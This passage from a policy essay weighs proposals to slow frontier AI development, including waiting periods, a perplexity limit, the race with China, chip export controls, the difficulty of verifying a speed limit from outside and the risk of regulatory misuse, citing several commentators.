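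This objection applies most clearly to fixed costs. If complying with a law costs $30 million a year, that is 0.15 per cent of revenue for a company earning $20 billion and 6 per cent for one that has just reached $500 million. Exempting small companies protects new entrants only until they grow. But a waiting period holds back the leader more than its followers, because a company using a model behind the frontier does not have to wait. A limit on perplexity would also let followers catch up with a leader that has stopped. These two rules would therefore be a poor way for incumbents to keep out competitors, though incumbents might still benefit if the rules made them harder to overtake.

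The objection about China is that a limit on American companies would not slow Chinese developers. In the essay that Freedom Bunker discusses, Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If a 60-day wait slowed American research by 13 per cent and Chinese developers kept their current speed, a six-month lead would last almost four years. With a 90-day wait, it would last almost three. That rate of loss is tolerable for now. The wait would be most useful for safety if models could build their successors in a week, but it would also endanger the American lead most then, because a country without the rule could complete about 50 generations in a year while the United States completed five or six.

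Amodei would combine the domestic limits with controls on exporting chips to China. The New Indian Express doubts that this solves the problem, citing a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the model's outcomes, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. The sprint ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse, and restricting its supply of chips does not change how it sees a catastrophe. The newspaper also doubts that anyone could verify a speed limit from outside, because a data centre training a successor model looks the same as one answering users' questions. Governments had a similar problem in 1963, when they banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left out underground tests, which they could not reliably detect from a distance.

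The political response was also discouraging. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Trump rejected a slowdown after Amodei's September essay, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times accused Amodei of trying to hold back Chinese AI through "regulatory monopolies". Lifland, by contrast, expects the necessary slowdown to last longer than the short American lead, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible to buy time and show China that the United States is serious about a deal.

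Le Pogam also objects that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would hold the power to stop it. That is unfair to Amodei's earlier writing. In June he asked for protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and for the power to block a release to be limited to four kinds of risk. But he did not explain how to keep an agency independent. A government could use thresholds to punish a company it disliked or, if it opposed any slowdown, set them so high that no model ever reached them. Developers could then cite the official threshold as proof that their models were safe.

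Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are unsure whether pacing AI development would do more good than harm, because a regulator could be misused. They would first give the government more information about automated AI research and develop technology to verify agreements between parties that don't trust each other. If slowing down became necessary, they would set thresholds for dangerous automation and encourage companies that passed one to move resources from the riskiest research to safety or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. A company could then keep its staff and computers busy after crossing a threshold, so it would lose less by admitting that it had crossed.
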